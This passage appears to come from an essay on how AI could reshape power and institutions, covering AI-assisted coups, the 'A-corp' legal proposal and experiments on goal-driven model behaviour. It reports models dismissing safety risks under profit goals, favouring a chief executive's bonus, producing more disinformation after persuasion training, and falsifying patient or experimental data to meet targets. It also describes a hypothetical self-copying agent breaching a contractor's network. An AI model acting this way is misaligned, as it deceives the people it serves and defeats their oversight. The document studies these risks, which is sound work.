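A coup could have the same result much faster. Plotters have always needed soldiers to obey them and officials to keep working afterwards. In 2025, researchers described three ways AI could help a small group seize power. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to him personally. Someone could secretly train a system to serve one person, and other institutions might adopt it without knowing. Or a small group could have sole access to the most capable systems and use them to plan, hack and design weapons.

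Milan Svolik's study suggests that insiders are usually the greatest threat to a dictator, so a dictator who replaced them with obedient machines would be much safer. An elected leader could use the same machines to stay in office after losing an election.

AI also blurs one of the clearest differences between companies and governments. A company has no army, but it could gain power over an army that runs on its software. The judges who upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic were similarly worried that a supplier shapes each new version of its model through training. But a supplier's restrictions could also prevent officials from turning AI against the public, so removing every private limit on military AI would probably remove some obstacles to a coup.

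Developers could train military systems to refuse illegal orders from anyone, and let several independent groups check the training for hidden loyalties. The difficult case is a constitutional crisis in which two people claim to be the lawful president. If a system refuses to choose between them, it may help whoever already controls the seat of government.

A person who seizes power this way also has to trust AI systems with force that humans can no longer easily take back. If the systems' goals differ from his, the coup may end with them in charge.

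### Companies run by AI

Arbel and colleagues would rather bring AI systems into the law than keep them out of institutions. They imagine an AI assistant that offers to speed up a woman's home internet. When she accepts, it creates 17 copies of itself. The copies consult models from other companies, and together these systems connect her house to a defence contractor's network without permission. Some of the systems no longer exist by the time the FBI arrives, and it's hard to know how many AI agents were involved, let alone which one to blame.

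One proposal is the "A-corp", a corporation that humans own and AI systems run. It could hold property, make contracts and go to court. A secure digital certificate would show which A-corp was behind each action, and every A-corp would have an identifiable human owner. The AI manager could give other AI systems limited permissions, such as the right to spend up to $100.

The certificate lets a court trace an action to a human. Arbel and colleagues also want the law to influence the AI systems directly, because their owners can't watch everything they do. An AI system needs money and computing power to achieve almost any goal, so it can be expected to avoid actions that would lead a court to take these resources away. This doesn't require the system to be conscious or to feel fear. Managers would also have reason to share control only with systems that have the same goals. Managers that chose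 badly would lose their resources and their A-corps would fail, like Alchian's travellers who chose roads without petrol.

Companies might register voluntarily to win customers' trust, but bystanders, such as a pedestrian hit by a vehicle, don't get to choose a registered company. The proposal would therefore eventually require AI systems to use an A-corp when they act independently in public, and businesses to check the systems' credentials.

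One objection is that an AI system might behave well until it had enough resources to turn on people. Arbel and colleagues answer that A-corps would acquire their resources where courts could see and confiscate them. An AI system that could prosper legally would have less to gain from rebelling, and other A-corps that benefited from trade would have a reason to help stop it. Under their proposal, though, the human owner could take all the profits and leave the AI system with nothing to protect. They suggest that owners might let successful AI managers spend some of the money on their own goals, as a kind of salary.

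Fines would also have the same weakness against A-corps as against ordinary companies, because neither can lose more than it owns. An A-corp's owners might also be liable, but only if they could reasonably have prevented the harm.

Another objection is that A-corps would speed up gradual disempowerment by accumulating wealth. Arbel and colleagues reply that AI will generate this wealth anyway, and that governments could tax A-corps and distribute the money. People could still vote to limit what A-corps may do. This reply is reasonable if elections keep working, but Kulveit and colleagues doubt that they will once governments depend on AI for revenue and security.

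A-corps might also be more dangerous than ordinary corporations because they could pursue goals more consistently. Human staff disagree, get distracted and sometimes refuse, so ordinary companies rarely pursue any goal with complete consistency. Arbel and colleagues expect competition to produce A-corps with coherent goals, and they welcome this because coherent agents respond predictably to penalties. But a coherent A-corp would also pursue a harmful goal more reliably whenever it expected to avoid a penalty.

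## AI systems told to pursue profit or the public good

Anyone who set up an A-corp would have to tell its AI manager what to aim for. Businesses already do this on a small scale when they write instructions for an AI assistant, and researchers have begun to test how a sentence about profit in those instructions changes the assistant's judgment. They have done much less testing of how a public agency's mandate would change it.

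### One paragraph about profit

Eric So (2026), in *The Profit Alignment Problem*, gave eight AI models the job of financial assistant at an invented maker of cleaning products. The assistant reported to the finance chief and the board, and company policy told it to alert the board to safety trends that could foreshadow a serious incident. In each trial, a model assessed one of three documents:

- Workplace accidents had risen from one to two to four over three quarters. The safety coordinator pointed out that this was still below the threshold for telling the board.
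- Near misses were several times as common on one shift as on the others. The safety manager credited a supervisor who encouraged people to report them.
- A bathroom cleaner had scored exactly on the boundary between two hazard classes for eye irritation. The regulatory manager preferred the milder class.

A careful reader could interpret any of these cases either way. He chose borderline ones because every model warns about an obvious danger, whatever goal it is given.

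Only one paragraph of the prompt changed between trials. One version gave no goal. Another included the instruction "Your primary objective is to maximize Meridian's profitability" and a warning that the model would be judged both on raising routine matters and on missing serious risks. A third added the consequences of each mistake. Each combination of model, document and prompt ran 50 times, for a total of 3,600 trials. Three AI models judged the reports, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was also one of the eight models tested.

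| | No goal | Maximise profit | Maximise profit, with costs spelled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports that dismissed the risk, compared with no goal | – | +6.8 percentage points | +5.4 percentage points |
| Reports that recommended alerting the board | 74.4% | 60.5% | 66.0% |
| Reasoning that admitted the risk, then dismissed it on financial grounds | 6.4% | 11.9% | 11.2% |

Models with a profit goal also rated the same facts as less serious. They rated a problem's severity as low more often than models without the goal, which almost never did so (0.3 per cent of ratings). The share of reports that rated the matter highly urgent was also 6 percentage points lower with the goal. The goal may change how a model describes a danger, as well as what it recommends. However, the models were asked only for "severity", and one with a profit goal could reasonably have rated the severity for the business.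 For this reason, So relies mainly on the recommendations to the board.

The models wrote out their reasoning before answering. More than 99 per cent of these traces mentioned the risk, with or without the profit goal, so the models hadn't overlooked it. With no goal, 56 per cent of traces argued that profit was a reason to raise the alarm, for instance because a lawsuit would cost more than an investigation. With the profit goal, this fell to 46.1 per cent, and the share that used profit to dismiss the risk rose from 24.2 to 36.1 per cent. A trace may not faithfully record how a model reached its answer, but the main result doesn't depend on the traces. When the judges rescored the reports without seeing the reasoning, the effect was 6.7 points instead of 6.8.

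The effect varied greatly between models. OpenAI's o4-mini dismissed risks 20.7 points more often when given the profit goal, while Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Qwen model hardly changed. In a small follow-up, o4-mini's shift dropped to about 3 points when it reasoned for longer. All eight models are small or old by current standards, so the 6.8-point average is poor evidence of how the best models would behave. The effect also extended beyond cleaning products, averaging 12 points across five other industries, although only the results for telecoms and merger advice were statistically significant on their own.

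### Adding a public purpose

The profit paragraph also included a warning to models about raising routine matters, and that warning alone might have caused the shift. A further study removed the warning and varied the goal across 3,240 trials with four models.

| Goal | Change in dismissals, in percentage points | Chance of a gap this large if the goal made no difference |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise efficiency | +9.7 | 0.3% |
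| Maximise growth | +9.7 | 0.3% |
| Maximise profit | +8.3 | 1.1% |
| Sound business judgment | +7.2 | 2.7% |
| Stakeholder aligned | +6.4 | 5.1% |
| Profit plus safety | +6.4 | 5.1% |
| Reasonable diligence | +6.1 | 6.2% |
| Safety only | +0.6 | 93% |

These results are a reason to doubt that adding a public purpose to a profit-seeking AI system's instructions will make it careful. "Profit plus safety" has a defect common in public mandates, because it sets two goals without giving their relative weights. But the study was too small to show that adding safety achieves nothing. The difference between "profit" and "profit plus safety" could easily be due to chance. Even if there were no real difference between "profit plus safety" and "safety only", a gap as large as the one observed would arise roughly 8 per cent of the time.

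The result for the safety goal can also be read in more than one way. If models were simply obeying orders, So argues, a safety goal would have made them more cautious, and it didn't. But the company's policies already told them to report worrying safety trends, so the goal may have added nothing. And since "sound business judgment" had nearly as large an effect as profit, the models may have been responding to business language in general.

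*Loyalty Capture* (So and Imas, 2026) tested a more direct remedy for a related problem. Eight models advised an invented company on spending decisions, such as whether to continue a research programme. The chief executive would get a $250,000 bonus if the year's operating income reached $9.8 million. In half of the trials, the forecast was $30,000 short, and cutting the programme would secure the bonus but harm the company's future.

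The shortfall led models to deepen their recommended cuts by 8.1 per cent of the budget when they reported to the chief executive and by 4.3 per cent when they reported to an outside auditor. That difference could be due to chance, but a follow-up gave stronger evidence of favouritism. Models reporting to the chief executive deepened their cuts by 12.2 per cent of the budget if the bonus was the chief executive's and by 4.2 per cent if it was another executive's. In Jensen and Meckling's terms, these models had become agents of the manager instead of the company.

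An instruction to consider all stakeholders reduced the effect by only about 3 per cent in the three most susceptible models. An instruction that called the bonus a conflict of interest, and told the model not to let it influence the advice, reduced it by 81 per cent across four models. An explicit exclusion worked much better than an extra thing to weigh. OpenAI's rule for its directors' safety decisions is an exclusion of this kind, while a public benefit corporation's duty to balance is not. (Directors also have careers and shareholders to think about, so a charter may not work as a prompt does.)

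### Training models to win customers and votes

A prompt only states a goal, while training rewards a model for achieving it. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, one Qwen and one Llama, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Each model wrote two versions of a message, 20 simulated people chose between them, and the training reinforced the winner. The more successful of two training methods also taught the model to predict what the audience would say about each version.

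The trained models then competed against their untrained versions, and another AI model checked the messages for harmful content. The table gives the results for the more successful method.

| Task and model | Contests won | Type of harm | Harmful messages before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misdescribed product | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misdescribed product | 0.9% | 1.3% |
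| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |

Harm rose in every row except Llama's social media posts, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. One trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone when the product description didn't mention silicone. Real people also preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 56.2 per cent of 925 comparisons.

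El and Zou summarise their findings with more dramatic figures:

- 6.3 per cent more sales came with 14.0 per cent more deceptive marketing.
- 4.9 per cent more votes came with 22.3 per cent more disinformation and 12.5 per cent more populist rhetoric.
- 7.5 per cent more engagement came with 188.6 per cent more disinformation and 16.3 per cent more encouragement of harmful behaviour.

Only the social media figures come from one model trained with one method. The election figures combine Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increase in harm, and the sales figures combine two training methods. When the simulated audience had demographic profiles instead of life stories, populism and misdescriptions of products still increased, but election disinformation didn't change on average.

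Training models to compete for votes increased disinformation, much as training them to compete for customers increased false advertising. This fits the theory that strong rewards do damage when they don't account for a harm, whether or not anyone is making a profit. But votes measure winning, and a model trained to win them has not been told to pursue the public good. The simulated voters also couldn't look anything up, whereas real voters sometimes catch a candidate lying.

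### Newer models under pressure

Li, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, tested 12 newer models on 40 tasks that gave them an incentive to break a rule to meet a performance target. In one, a model had to invite at least 50 eligible patients to join a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 on file qualified. Minimax-M2.7 met the target by treating the other 25 patients' test results as probable typing errors and overwriting them, much as the Chinese officials changed records to stay under their accident ceilings.

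Claude Opus 4.7 committed no serious violations in 80 runs. Most of the models committed them in at least 25 per cent of their runs, and Grok 4.20 did so in 62.8 per cent. Newer models weren't reliably safer. The rate for OpenAI's models rose from 6.3 per cent with GPT-5.1 to 21.2 per cent with GPT-5.5. When asked afterwards to judge their actions, most models recognised most of their violations as unethical.

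The institutional setting also seemed to matter. Models that checked experimental data for a journal submission manipulated it in 66.7 per cent of runs, but models that did almost the same job for a US National Science Foundation grant renewal did so in 4.5 per cent. Perhaps the models associated a public funder with stricter accountability. The comparison covers only two scenarios, with at most 24 runs each, so some other detail of the wording could explain the gap.

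### Models that work as an organisation

The evidence so far concerns models working alone, but companies and agencies divide their work. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single models with teams of copies that played managers, specialists and interns. In ten tasks, based on cases in which US regulators had punished companies, a consultancy had to write business proposals. In two others, a software team had to build a news recommender and a system for deciding which hospital patients to treat for sepsis.

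Teams using Claude Opus 4.1 did better than single models on the business goals and worse on ethics. In the consultancy, Shen and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, measured ethics against Anthropic's published principles for Claude. Single models refused more tasks, but that explained only about 22 per cent of the gap. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing where they came from also found the teams' work less ethical.

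Two things seem to have gone wrong. Managers split the work into narrow pieces, and an agent that was only forecasting revenue rarely considered who might be harmed. Colleagues ignored the agents that did raise concerns, and then stopped emailing them. Boeing's engineers may have faced a similar problem, although nobody in this case had a career to protect.

With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the ethical gap between single models and teams almost disappeared in the consultancy and the sepsis task. In the news task, both improved, but the gap stayed the same. OpenAI's models showed no consistent gap, partly because GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics even when it worked alone.

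### The missing public agency

None of these experiments compares a model given a government agency's mandate with one given a company's. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (2026) reviewed 1,304 papers on tests of AI agents and concluded that the tests don't meet public sector requirements. A few studies come close to comparing the two mandates.

Vedanta and Kumaraguru (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, had models play institutions such as a treasury, a central bank and a parliament, each with its own objectives and powers. They compared three invented systems of government, labelled communist, socialist and federal, and measured the share of runs with severe corruption. The rates were 50, 10 and 17 per cent respectively for GPT-5-mini, and 10, 0 and 40 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The socialist version, which spread authority and oversight most widely, had the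 lowest rate with both models.

Vedanta and Kumaraguru conclude that the structure of government matters more than the choice of model, except for models that are corrupt under any structure. That exception is large, since one Qwen model was severely corrupt in every run. Judging by the percentages, most combinations of model and structure also appear to have had only about ten runs. GPT-5-mini behaved similarly in a simulated stock market, so the corruption may have little to do with government itself.

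A model told that it is a government may act as people expect governments to act, whatever the rewards, so assigning the role alone may not test a public mandate. In *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026) had four small models play an industrialist, a government, an activist and a citizen. In 12 scenarios, the payoffs favoured pollution and weak regulation. When the prompts described each character's motives, the models almost never settled on that outcome, even if they could see the payoffs. Two Qwen models did so 65 to 90 per cent of the time, but only when the prompts showed the payoffs and left out the descriptions.

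In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) tested AI models on realistic public work, including a city's budget round and a hospital's staffing plan, without telling them what the city or hospital was trying to achieve. Given open-ended prompts such as "Do what you want", ten models read the records in 96.9 per cent of runs but produced something in only 18.7 per cent. An official with a vague mandate can still rely on colleagues, habits and a boss to work out what to do next.

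A better experiment would give the same models the same document, such as a report of rising contamination at a waterworks. Half would work for a company seeking profit, and half for an agency legally required to provide safe and affordable water. Some models in each half would also have a target to meet, such as a spending limit. Researchers could then separate the effect of the mandate from the effect of the pressure to meet a target.
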